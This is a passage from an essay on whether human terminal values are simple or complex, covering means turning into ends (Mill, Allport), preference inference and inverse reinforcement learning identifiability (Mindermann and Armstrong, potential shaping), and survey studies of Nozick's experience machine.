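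He still thinks a pure fitness-seeker is possible in principle, because a designer could give it the necessary knowledge. But the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides write in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that a goal such as "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. If they are right, the gene-spreading agent described earlier could not exist, although the maze walker example would be unaffected.

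### Executing adaptations

Yudkowsky's argument develops an idea from the same chapter, in which Tooby and Cosmides describe organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness. An *adaptation* is an inherited mechanism that spread because it solved a problem that ancestors repeatedly faced. Selection built these mechanisms in the past, and they now produce behavior in response to whatever they encounter. It cannot adjust what an individual does in a particular situation. To explain why Susan salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how it met the body's needs when salt was harder to get, rather than how salting her eggs increases her fitness. Some mechanisms probably do pursue goals, but likely immediate ones such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant".

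Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, quote a rival view from Robin Dunbar, who studies primate societies. Dunbar suggested that the variety of social systems within a species might come from applying one rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible, in different circumstances. He expected to find only a handful of universal traits, probably corresponding to needs like warmth, food and procreation. This is close to Simon's account of the ant, which follows a simple rule but takes a complicated path because the beach is complicated.

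We can test the two views against each other in circumstances that no ancestor met. An agent that followed Dunbar's rule would lose interest in sugar where sugar did harm, and would use contraception only to space out births. Many people still want sugar where it harms them, and want sex without children. This is in effect the third-alternative test with fitness in place of happiness. Because these desires persist where they no longer serve fitness, people do not want sugar or sex for the sake of fitness.

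In the evolutionary case, "means turned into ends" is a metaphor. Parental love evolved because it helped spread genes, but no parent had to value children for the sake of gene counts before loving them for themselves. Natural selection cannot form expectations, so it cannot value anything as a means either. Tooby and Cosmides trace the error of calling parental love "really" instrumental to the habit of describing causes as if they were purposes. Physicists also talk this way when they say that a muon "wants" to decay, which is harmless unless someone takes it literally.

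In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky separates four things that people run together when they talk about what a trait is "for":

| | A screwdriver | The taste for sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A designer imagined it turning screws | Ancestors who liked sugar ate more of it and left more descendants |
| Shape | A handle and a blade | A sensor on the tongue, with circuits that make a person want similar food |
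| Consequence | It turns a screw, or slips and cuts a hand | Where sugar is cheap, people may grow fat and have fewer children |
| Meaning | Whatever its user intends, such as chiseling | Whatever the eater thinks of eating chocolate |

Evolutionary theory fills in the first row. A person's terminal values depend on how the person is now, and the first row is only indirect evidence of that.

### How far the origin of human drives supports complex values

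Complicated action is some indirect evidence of complicated values, because natural selection could plausibly have produced such values. According to Tooby and Cosmides, selection has no special tendency to build organisms on simple, general principles, because it keeps whatever modifications help, whether or not they add complexity. They compare a species to a ship that its crew must repair plank by plank at sea. They expect psychologists to find "a complex pluralism of mechanisms" rather than a few equations like those of electromagnetism.

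They also argue that adaptations reflect the recurring features of ancestral environments in detail. A fitness-seeker would have to learn about winters, rivals and relatives, and this knowledge would be part of its beliefs. Selection has instead built responses to them into the organism. A simple criterion and a complicated environment can therefore produce an organism that needs a long description.

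However, the long part of the description may be machinery rather than values. Tooby and Cosmides take the eye as their model of an adaptation. The eye and its associated circuits have many thousands of specialized features, including ones that detect edges and keep colors steady as the light changes. Nobody wants these features as ends. They belong to the machinery that forms beliefs and selects actions, and Alexander's blue-minimizing robot shows that such machinery can run without any goal. A person could therefore have many evolved mechanisms but only a few terminal values.

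Yudkowsky's account of rewards also has two readings. When human ancestors began to plan, they may have pursued fat, sex and allies, or only the pleasant feelings these produced. On the second reading, they had one end with many triggers rather than many ends, and a hedonist could accept the entire story. Yudkowsky's refusal of the discovery pill favors the first reading, at least for him, but the evolutionary history does not settle which reading is right, or whether people would keep their evolved drives after reflection, which was Dai's question.

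### What a genome can hold

The size of the human genome sets a rough upper limit on how much of anyone's values could be inherited through DNA. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Everyone carries two copies, but these are so alike that the second adds little. Given the machinery that reads DNA, a program that contained the genome would be enough to print the inherited design, so the K of that design cannot be much more than 6 billion bits. (The egg cell and the womb contain information of their own, which the figure leaves out.)

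This limit is very loose. At 2,000 characters to a page, 750 million bytes would fill 375,000 pages. A thousandth of that would be 375 pages, enough for a book-length description of human values. The table of scores for every combination of Frankena's eighteen goods, which needed 2.6 million bits, would take up less than one two-thousandth of the genome. The limit therefore supports neither the claim that human values are simple nor the claim that they are complex, because the genome's length shows how much it could hold about values, not how much it does.

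Learning can take a person past the limit. An adult's values may depend on everything the adult has experienced:

K(adult values) ≤ K(inherited design) + K(experience) + c

A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for fifty years takes in 365 million words. At ten bits a word, that is 3.65 billion bits, more than half of what the genome can hold, not counting everything else the person saw, touched or tasted. The brain has room to keep much of this information. It has roughly a hundred trillion connections between cells, more than 16,000 for each bit in the genome, so the genome cannot specify them one by one.

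Culture preserves a great deal of detail that people can learn. No gene describes a Bach cantata, so someone who loves a particular cantata must have learned its details by hearing it. But the amount of detail in culture, too, sets only an upper limit on how complicated people's values could be. People forget most of what they hear, and much of what they remember consists of beliefs, like the taxi driver's map of the city. Learning makes terminal values more complicated only if some of what people learn becomes an end.

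### Mill on money and virtue

John Stuart Mill describes how a means could become an end in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He says money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", since its only worth is in what it buys. Yet many people come to want money more than they want to spend it, and this desire can keep growing even as they lose interest in the things it could buy. Mill explains this by association, in which people begin to want money directly because it has helped them get so many of the things they want. Power and fame work in much the same way, although each also brings some immediate pleasure.

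Mill gives the same account of virtue. People at first wanted it only because it led to pleasure and protected them from pain, but they can learn to love it for itself. He would tolerate the love of money, power or fame until it did more harm than good, but would encourage the love of virtue as far as possible, because nothing else in a person benefits others so much.

Mill uses these cases to defend the view that people have one ultimate end, happiness, though he might have concluded that they have many. He argues that someone who wants money for its own sake wants it as a part of their happiness. Music and health, he thinks, are also parts of happiness, not means to "a collective something termed happiness".

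On this account, "happiness" may be only a name for a long list of things, as "well-being" can be. The miser's happiness includes money and the music lover's includes particular pieces of music, so a description of what each wants has to name these things.

Mill does try to unify the list by saying that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because awareness of having it is pleasant, or because awareness of lacking it is painful. He calls this a question of fact, to be decided by careful self-observation. But he then says that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact. If so, the claim that people desire only what pleases them is true by definition, and gives no information about how many different things they desire.

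An activity that outlasts its original purpose has not necessarily become an end, because, as Mill also points out, people continue some things merely from habit. A person with a settled purpose may carry on after the pleasure has gone, and may even desire the thing only because they have resolved to do it. The man who still plays the cello forty years after the neighbor moved away may love playing, or he may just be used to it.

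### Functional autonomy

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, made the change from means to ends a general principle of personality. Many psychologists of the time explained adult interests by a short list of instincts. William McDougall, for instance, traced both a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac and a philanthropist's kindness to the parental instinct. Allport thought this approach had failed, and cited the wide differences between the published lists as evidence. He held that adult motives are almost infinitely varied, and that they grow out of earlier motives but then sustain themselves. Any remaining link to the earlier motives is "historical, not functional", just as a full-grown tree came from a seed but is no longer fed by it.

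One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker, yet longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a craftsman who cannot bring himself to do sloppy work, even when careful work costs him money. A third is a mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the law and the neighbors, or hopes for support in old age, but she grows to love him. Years later he is a criminal who drains her savings, and she stands by him even though the neighbors criticize her for indulging him.

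Allport offers these as familiar types, not as people he had studied. The mother's case still illustrates well what evidence for a new end would look like, because all her original reasons have disappeared or now count against what she does.

His experimental evidence is less useful for this question. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. Rats trained on a long route kept using it for a time after learning a short one. In another experiment, a researcher put collodion, a sticky solution, on rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. A mollusk that burrows with the tides keeps the same rhythm for several days in a laboratory. All of these animals kept up a behavior after its cause had gone, but few people would say that the mollusk values keeping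 to that rhythm. Habit explains the results just as well, and habits are part of the planner rather than part of an animal's values.

McDougall had already objected that if using a means could turn it into a motive, then walking, talking and dressing ought to become overwhelming passions, since people do them every day. Allport replied that a skill supplies its own drive only while a person is still perfecting it. A learner wants to drive for its own sake, but an experienced driver usually wants to get somewhere. Art, science and love can hold a person's interest for life because nobody ever finishes perfecting them.

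This reply makes the theory more believable, and implies that most means never become ends. Someone who wants a shorter list of motives could then say that Allport has found a single one, the wish to complete what one has begun. But that wish would not explain why the sailor misses the sea in particular, when he could take up any other unfinished task.

Allport expected people to complain that science cannot deal with motives that are different in everyone. He answered that a general law may explain how uniqueness comes about. The bound on complexity can express the same idea. Suppose a fixed rule determines which means become ends. Then:

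K(present values) ≤ K(original values) + K(life history) + K(rule) + c

The original values and the rule by which means turn into ends may both have short descriptions. If the present values need a long description, the extra length comes from the person's history.

For example, suppose the maze walker always enters at the same square, passes through twenty squares on its way to the exit, and after many trips comes to like those twenty for their own sake. Someone who knows the maze, the entrance and the exit can work out which squares they are. Anyone else would need a list, which could take up to 69 bits (somewhat less in practice, because the squares have to form a path), compared with 6.6 bits for the exit alone. Some of the maze's complexity has become part of the walker's values. If the exit moved, a walker that only wanted to leave would drop the old route immediately, but this one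 would have a reason to go back to it.

### Money as a tool and as a drug

Psychologists have asked whether Mill was right about money. In *Money as tool, money as drug*, Stephen Lea and Paul Webley (2006) consider why money motivates people so strongly when it has no biological significance in itself. They describe two possible explanations. People may use money as a tool to get things that do matter biologically. Or money may act like a drug, which imitates the effect of a natural incentive without providing the benefit that led people to evolve to seek that incentive.

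Lea and Webley reviewed theory and evidence about money and concluded that Tool Theory alone leaves some phenomena unexplained, and that adding Drug Theory explains them. They suggest that money exploits human instincts for trading and for playing with objects.

Their conclusion supports Mill's observation that people do not want money only for what it buys, but it does not confirm his explanation, because a drug can act on an existing drive without ever having been a means to anything. Sanabria (2006) argued in a comment that conditioning links evolution to money more clearly than instinct does, which is closer to Mill's account of association. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors*, another 2006 comment, objects that the distinction between tools and drugs is too loose to explain much about money, since it is ambiguous even when applied to food, sex and drugs themselves.

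Drug Theory also doesn't show that anyone values money as an end. The desire for money that Tool Theory doesn't explain could come from a value, a mistaken belief or a habit, as could the second maze walker's avoidance of gray squares. Alexander's green button suggests a way to tell some of these cases apart. Some people would gladly press a button that removed their craving for money beyond its uses. A miser who refused because he would then save less would be treating money as something he values.

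Walsh (2006) objected that Lea and Webley's approach leaves no room for a rational, non-instrumental attitude to money. This is a serious problem for using the approach to judge whether such attitudes are justified, but it matters less for describing what people value, because a terminal value does not have to be rational or admirable. The miser may be wrong about what is worth having and still value money for its own sake.

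### Doubts about the line between means and ends

John Dewey would have objected to the idea that means become ends by crossing a sharp boundary between the two. In 1939 he described means and ends as a continuum. People form an aim while dealing with a particular difficulty, revise it as they discover what achieving it requires, and, once they achieve it, treat it as a means or an obstacle to whatever they do next. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. After a house burns down with pigs inside, people find that they like the taste and start building houses and burning them down whenever they want pork. Dewey thought this practice would not be absurd if people could judge ends without considering the means.

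The formal sketch can accommodate most of what Dewey observed. "Pork and a house" is a different outcome from "pork and no house", and an agent that loves pork can prefer the first. An end may also have further effects without ceasing to be an end. Dewey also suggested, more damagingly for the sketch, that people do not have settled ends before they start to deliberate. If he was right, a person has no fixed utility function to measure, and we can say how complicated their terminal values are only at a particular time.

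Korsgaard and Shelly Kagan accept that people value some things as ends, but they deny that this value must be independent of usefulness. In one of Korsgaard's examples, a woman may value her mink coat for its own sake, but only on the condition that it keeps her warm. This description fits her reactions to two reasonable tests that give opposite answers. She would refuse to swap the coat for an equally warm anorak, which suggests that it is more than a means to warmth, but she would lose interest in it if it stopped keeping out the cold, which suggests that it was only a means.

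Kagan argued in 1998 that being useful can be part of what makes a thing valuable as an end. In his example, someone might treasure Lincoln's pen because of what Lincoln used it to do, without intending to write with it.

In these cases, a thing's value as an end depends on its usefulness. Describing them still requires the distinction between means and ends. But the description of someone's values gets longer, because an entry such as "mink coats" must also include its condition. Simple conditions add little length. If each of Frankena's eighteen goods counted only when a particular selection of the other seventeen was present, stating all the conditions would take at most 306 bits (18 × 17).

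The pen also shows that a thing's history can matter to the person who values it, but that history does not determine whether they value it as a means or as an end. A dealer may want the same pen only to sell it. Allport writes of motives in general that "whatever drives, drives now". The fact that love or accomplishment began as a means to pleasure or survival therefore does not prove that it is still one, nor does a long history of usefulness prove that a new end has formed.

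Suppose two sailors joined the same ship for the same wages and served on it for thirty years. An employer offers each a generous pension on the condition that he never goes to sea again. One accepts at once, and the other, who needs the money just as much, refuses because he cannot bear to give up sailing.

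## What conduct, thought experiments and surveys reveal about ends

The sailor who turns down the pension seems to value the sea for its own sake, but he may be unable to picture himself ashore. His shipmate seems to have gone to sea for the money, but he may love sailing and fear poverty more. Anyone who wants to show that people have one end, or thousands, must infer what someone ultimately values from evidence like this.

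### One habit and three sets of values

In 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much an observer could learn about a person's values from knowing what the person would do in every situation. The observer has to split this conduct into the values and a planner, which contains all of the person's rationality, biases and habits.

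Suppose that a canteen serves soup and salad, and Ana always takes the soup. At least three agents would do the same:

| | Value of soup | Value of salad | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximizer | 1 | 0 | Take the dish with the higher value |
| Perfect minimizer | −1 | 0 | Take the dish with the lower value |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Take soup, whatever the values are |

The minimizer prefers salad but takes soup because it reliably picks what it likes least. The creature of habit doesn't care what it eats. Watching for longer would not tell them apart, because each takes soup every day. A more ordinary explanation could also be that Ana would prefer salad but takes soup because she is hungry and the soup counter comes first.

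Ana may value soup more, value salad more, or value them equally. A planner picks either soup or salad for each of these three rankings, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible planners and 24 combinations of planner and ranking. Each ranking leads to soup under exactly four planners. If an observer starts by treating all 24 combinations as equally likely and then watches Ana eat soup for a year, all three rankings remain as likely as before.

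Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for any conduct and any values, some planner turns those values into that conduct. The proof takes one line, because a planner can prescribe the same conduct whatever the values are.

The result matters to anyone who wants to act on Ana's behalf. Suppose a friend has to order her lunch and knows nothing about her planner. If the friend tosses a coin, Ana loses on average half of what is at stake, whichever dish she prefers, and no other method guarantees a smaller loss. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that extends this to longer sequences of choices. However someone chooses without knowing the true values, the loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some of the values that could be the true ones.

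The same ambiguity affects how complicated a person's values appear. We could explain Ana's whole life, instead of her lunch, in two ways. In the first, she has no values and a planner that lists everything she does. In the second, she has a very simple planner, which takes whatever action is most rewarding at that moment, and values that reward exactly what she does. Both explanations fit the same conduct, but the description of her values is almost empty in the first and about as long as a description of her whole life in the second.

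### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

An observer might apply Occam's razor and look for the planner and values that together have the shortest description. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this would not lead the observer to the pair that thoughtful people would recognize as a fair account of what the person wants and where they go wrong.

Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity and starts from the earlier bound on conduct:

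1. Running the planner on the values produces the conduct, so the conduct is at most slightly more complex than the intended pair.
2. A program that prints the conduct can also print the creature of habit, by adding the instruction "do this whatever the values are". So the creature of habit is at most slightly more complex than the conduct.
3. The creature of habit is therefore at most slightly more complex than the intended pair, however elegant the intended pair may be.

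Suppose that each conversion takes 100 bits and that Ana's conduct takes a million. The intended pair then takes at least 999,900 bits and the creature of habit at most 1,000,100, so the intended pair is at most 200 bits shorter, out of about a million.

The reversed pair is even closer in complexity. Negating both the values and the planner turns a maximizer into a minimizer with opposite values, and negating both again turns it back. Each change takes only a short instruction, so the two pairs always have nearly the same complexity, and simplicity gives an observer almost no reason to prefer Ana's values to their exact opposite.

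These steps depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair is named "0" and every rival has a very long name. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

So far the argument shows only that the odd pairs are nearly as simple as any other. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the odd ones, which would make Occam's razor favor the wrong answer. They give three reasons. First, a full account of human biases needs a great deal of detail, including the size of every effect. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger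 for chocolate than for wine. Second, people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and sometimes change when they hear an opposing argument, so choosing one account of rationality adds information that the conduct doesn't contain. Third, philosophers and economists have searched for a simple way to read off preferences from behavior and have not found one.

### Kokotajlo's objection and Armstrong's answer

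Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher trained in philosophy, objected that none of these three reasons is sufficient. The creature of habit contains a complete description of the conduct, which a short program would have to generate. Perhaps the shortest way to generate everything Ana does is to run her real planner on her real values. In that case the intended pair is simpler than every alternative, even if it is enormously complicated. The creature of habit is slightly longer because it contains the intended pair.

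Kokotajlo also thought the argument would count equally against Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events by combining initial conditions with laws. They could instead suppose that the universe began as an empty void and that its only law is a list of everything that ever happens. This theory is at most slightly longer than the best real one, for the same reason as the creature-of-habit account. If such rivals do not discredit Occam's razor in physics, he saw no reason why they should discredit it here.

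Armstrong answered that the intended pair has to specify more than its rivals do. Besides generating Ana's conduct, it has to determine how far each of her choices falls short of what would serve her values best. In the odd pairs, that shortfall is trivial to specify. Under the creature-of-habit pair, for example, Ana never makes a mistake, because nothing would be better or worse for her. Armstrong compared the pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two detailed pictures should be longer than one that unpacks into the first picture and a blank, unless the second picture can be derived simply from the first.

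Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what Armstrong needed to prove. If the shortest description that generates the conduct is the one containing the real planner and values, it already includes the information about Ana's mistakes. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but thought it less likely because nobody had found a simple way to derive people's mistakes from their conduct.

Kokotajlo's objection succeeds against the claim that the intended pair must be longer than the odd ones, but it does less to answer the problem of the reversed pair. He pointed out that scientists still use Occam's razor even though anyone can add two canceling minus signs to any theory. In physics, though, the altered theory makes the same predictions, so choosing it by mistake does little harm, whereas a friend who mistakes Ana's values for their opposite will order her the wrong lunch every day. Even if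 the true pair is always a few symbols shorter, that difference depends on the choice of programming language and is a poor basis for deciding what someone wants.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when this helps to predict what it will do. The follow-up essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with a practice in which people ascribe preferences to someone to find out what would satisfy them. Modeling Ana as a creature of habit predicts her lunch perfectly but would be useless to a friend who wanted to please her.

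Mindermann and Armstrong don't conclude that people's preferences are unknowable. People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. They must therefore share some assumptions about what people tend to want and how people tend to go wrong, and they could not have learned these from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions*. Armstrong said that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the odd pairs described above, but that others almost as odd would take their place. Someone who kept excluding them would end up specifying the intended pair by hand.

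### What conduct reveals when the planner is known

Suppose the observer knows the planner. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behavior, usually assumes a planner that is perfect or makes random errors of a known kind. It represents goals with a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes. The agent tries to maximize the total, usually giving later rewards less weight. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists who estimate preferences from people's choices have arrived at much the same mathematics.

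Even a perfect planner's behavior leaves some ambiguity about its rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Amin and Singh, lists three sources of this ambiguity. First, if every action has the same reward, any behavior is optimal. Second, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change what the agent does, though this is harmless because it only changes the units. Third, two different reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. This third source includes a case that bears on means and ends.

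Imagine two women who may walk to a concert in the evening, either directly or by way of a café. Each ends the evening at the concert hall or at home. The first cares only about the concert. The second also gets 4 units of reward on arriving at the café and loses 4 on leaving it. Ignoring any discount for delay, their evenings have the following totals:

| Evening | Cares only about the concert | Also cares about the café |
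|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Café, then home | 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Straight to the concert | 10 | 10 |
| Café, then the concert | 10 | 4 − 4 + 10 = 10 |

Every evening has the same total value for both women, so they have the same reasons to choose it. An observer cannot tell whether both women treat the café only as a stop on the way or one of them values it for its own sake.

The general form of this trick is *potential shaping*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward R for moving from s to a new state s′ as follows:

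new R = old R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the factor by which the agent discounts a reward that comes one step later. The agent gains a state's potential when it enters that state and loses the potential when it leaves, so its best behavior stays the same. In the example, the café has a potential of 4 and everywhere else has 0.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what different kinds of behavior leave undetermined about an agent's reward function. If an agent makes random errors of a standard kind, its behavior cannot reveal whether its reward function has been changed by potential shaping, or by moving reward among the possible results of an action without altering the average. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that this ambiguity remains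 however rich the data of this sort are, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions.

The ambiguity arises because behavior provides too few numbers to determine the rewards. With ten situations and three actions in each, a reward function that depends on both contains thirty numbers. The behavior gives only twenty independent probabilities, because the three probabilities in each situation have to add up to 1. This leaves one number undetermined for each situation, so the potentials can be chosen freely. Economists often get around this by assuming they know the reward for one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though they fit the behavior perfectly.

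They also describe an extreme case in which an observer sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. These rewards always fit the person's behavior, and they describe someone who values each step for itself and has no reason to look further ahead. The formula for potential shaping turns the person's real rewards into these when the potential of each state is the total reward the person can expect from there onward. The instrumental value of each step is then counted as terminal value.

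Errors can make behavior more informative. An agent that never makes mistakes always takes the better of two options, so its choices don't show how much better that option is. If the agent instead errs more often when the options are close in value, following a standard formula, it might choose the better option 73 percent of the time when the difference is one unit and 88 percent when it is two. An observer could then work out the size of the difference from the frequencies. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

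Knowing what people value can help an observer infer what they believe, just as knowing how they choose actions helps the observer infer what they value. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed each server wanted only to win the game. With some further assumptions, the researchers could estimate how the players believed serve direction affected their chances. Someone studying people's ultimate values can't begin by assuming what those values are.

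Some researchers now look for rewards that reproduce a player's behavior, even if they are not the true rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games in which one player responds to another. If the responding player's rewards depend on five unknown weights and the player has only five actions, the true weights cannot be worked out, because five actions provide only four independent comparisons. The paper therefore looks for rewards that would produce approximately the same responses. Such rewards are enough to predict what the player will do, but they may count as an end something the player values only as a means.

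### What a change of environment adds

The two concertgoers would behave differently if the café stayed open all night and the concert hall closed, because arriving at the café would no longer lead to leaving it. The first woman would have no reason to go to the café, while the second would go there and stay, keeping her 4 units.

Rawat and Rust report a general result by Haoyang Cao and colleagues from 2021. An observer who sees the same agent in two environments can recover the agent's rewards, except for a constant added to all of them, if the environments' rules of cause and effect differ enough. This supports the method behind the third-alternative test, which separates possible ends by imagining circumstances in which they no longer occur together.

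A change of environment can also show how little the observer had learned. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function that fits perfectly in one environment may be almost arbitrary in the parts of another environment where actions have different effects. This result applies when rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

Observing an agent in more environments does not remove the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong found. Cao and colleagues' result assumes that the observer already knows the planner. If Ana takes salad on the day the canteen moves it to the front, that rules out a habit of always taking soup, but she may still have a habit of taking whatever comes first. A planner can contain a separate habit for every environment that anyone has tried or will try.

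An observer who misjudges how someone plans can easily mistake a means for an end. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. The person divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Exercise is then the immediate next step, and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home instead.

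Psychologists have found that people often discount the future in roughly this way. An observer who assumed consistent planning and saw someone buy a membership but never use it would have to conclude that the person likes buying memberships at least as much as going straight home. The observer would then be attributing an end the person doesn't have. Skalse and Abate also prove that for agents who discount like this, even an observer with the right model of the planner generally cannot work out the best course of action from their behavior.

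Skalse and Abate argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that no one can realistically build an error-free model of human planning, because a complete model would answer many of the main questions of psychology. The practical question is how much damage a small error does. They cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and better models reduced those errors.

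People can also say what they want. One participant in the exchange between Kokotajlo and Armstrong suggested that remarks such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now" are evidence about how conduct divides into values and mistakes, and would rule out the odd pairs. Armstrong replied that remarks are also behavior, and that the listener still must decide whether the speaker is sincere and what the words refer to. With ordinary assumptions about sincerity, though, remarks greatly extend the range of evidence, because people can say what they would do in environments nobody can build.

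### Moore's isolation test

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore proposed a test for whether a thing is good as an end. He recommended imagining that it existed entirely by itself and asking whether its existence would still be good. A means loses its value in isolation because it has nothing left to lead to.

Moore used the test against Henry Sidgwick, who doubted that beauty has any value apart from people's experience of it. Moore imagined one world that was as beautiful as possible and another that was a heap of filth, neither of which anyone had ever seen or could ever see. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. If he was right, beauty is good for its own sake, though perhaps not very good, since he thought the enjoyment of beauty was worth far more than beauty nobody enjoys.

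Moore's test is meant to exclude observers and consequences. Readers have trouble excluding them, because imagining a beautiful world is already a way of enjoying it. People have also spent their lives in places where beautiful surroundings were pleasant and filth carried disease. A reaction formed under those conditions may persist when Moore removes the reasons for it, just as the cellist may keep playing for a neighbor who has gone. We would therefore expect both a person who values beauty as an end and a person with a strong habit of preferring it to choose the beautiful world.

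Imagining a thing in isolation can also remove too much. Friendship cannot exist without friends, and Lincoln's pen would lose the history that makes someone treasure it. Moore himself held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, so on his view a thing that seems worthless alone may still add a great deal to a life.

### The experience machine

Unlike Moore's example, which removes all experience, Robert Nozick's in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) removes only the events that a person seems to experience. He imagined a machine that could stimulate a person's brain so that they seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their head. They could choose their experiences in advance and come out every two years to choose more, but while inside they would not know that none of it was happening.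 Other people could plug in too, so the person would not need to stay out to look after them.

Nozick expected people to refuse a machine that offered them better experiences than their lives did. He suggested that they want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. If experience were the only thing they valued for its own sake, they would have no reason to turn the machine down.

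Refusing to enter the experience machine shows that someone values more than experience only if they have no other reason to refuse. They may doubt that it would work, worry about who would run it, or find the tank disgusting. They may also be reluctant to give up their current life for any other, real or simulated.

Habit could distort the answer even if the person accepts every detail of the story. In ordinary life, people who mistake a fantasy for a friendship usually suffer for it, so they learn to care whether their friends are real. A hedonist can say that this learned concern makes people refuse the machine, even though the machine has removed the suffering that once justified the concern. But a learned concern may have become an end, as Mill thought the love of money could, so the hedonist has to explain why this reaction is a leftover habit and not a value.

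### What people say about the machine

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested people's reluctance to give up a familiar life by reversing the experience machine story. He asked 72 undergraduates to imagine that a stranger at their door tells them they have been connected to an experience machine by mistake. They can disconnect, or stay connected and forget the conversation. De Brigard told one group nothing more about life outside the machine, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

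If people care strongly about living in reality, most should disconnect when they have no particular reason to fear it. In the first group, 46 percent chose to stay, as did 87 percent of those who would have woken up in prison and even half of those who would have become rich artists. De Brigard concluded that answers to Nozick's question owe much to *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer what one already has.

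In a 2014 follow-up, Dan Weijers gave people a version of Nozick's original story, and 84 percent refused to connect. Some gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the risk of a breakdown. He then wrote a version meant to remove the influence of the status quo. In it, a stranger has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had most of his best experiences, and must now choose one for good. Weijers asked what would be best for the stranger himself. Answers divided fairly evenly, and Weijers concluded that his version gave no strong evidence for or against the view that only experience matters to well-being.

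In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the experience machine with two pills. Of the participants, 29 percent were willing to use the machine, 53 percent were willing to take a pill that produced pleasant experiences, and 89 percent were willing to take a pill that improved their overall functioning.

| Study | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, life outside unspecified | 46% |
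| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up a rich artist | 50% |
| Weijers | Enter the machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill for pleasant experiences | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill for better functioning | 89% |

Professional philosophers are at least as reluctant as other people to enter the experience machine. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's large 2020 survey, about 13 percent accepted or leaned toward entering it and 77 percent were against it.

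A rough calculation suggests that a preference for the status quo could explain 30 of the 84 percentage points of refusal in Weijers's version. It assumes that some people always choose reality, some always choose the machine, and the rest stay wherever they are. In Weijers's version 84 percent refuse to connect, so the other 16 percent always choose the machine. In De Brigard's version with no details about life outside, 46 percent stay connected. That group includes the 16 percent who always choose the machine, so the other 30 percent are people who stay wherever they are. The remaining 54 percent always choose reality.

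These figures are only illustrative, because the two studies used different people and different scenarios. De Brigard's groups had about 24 members each, so a result near 50 percent could easily be off by 20 points. Still, status quo bias alone does not explain the pattern, because it should have led nearly everyone in De Brigard's study to stay connected. But it is hard to see why far more people would stay in a machine than would enter one if nobody had such a bias.

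The prison version adds evidence that people weigh at least two things. Most people who might have chosen reality in the abstract gave it up when it meant living in prison. That would be strange if contact with reality were their only end, but someone who also values a pleasant life could easily make that choice.

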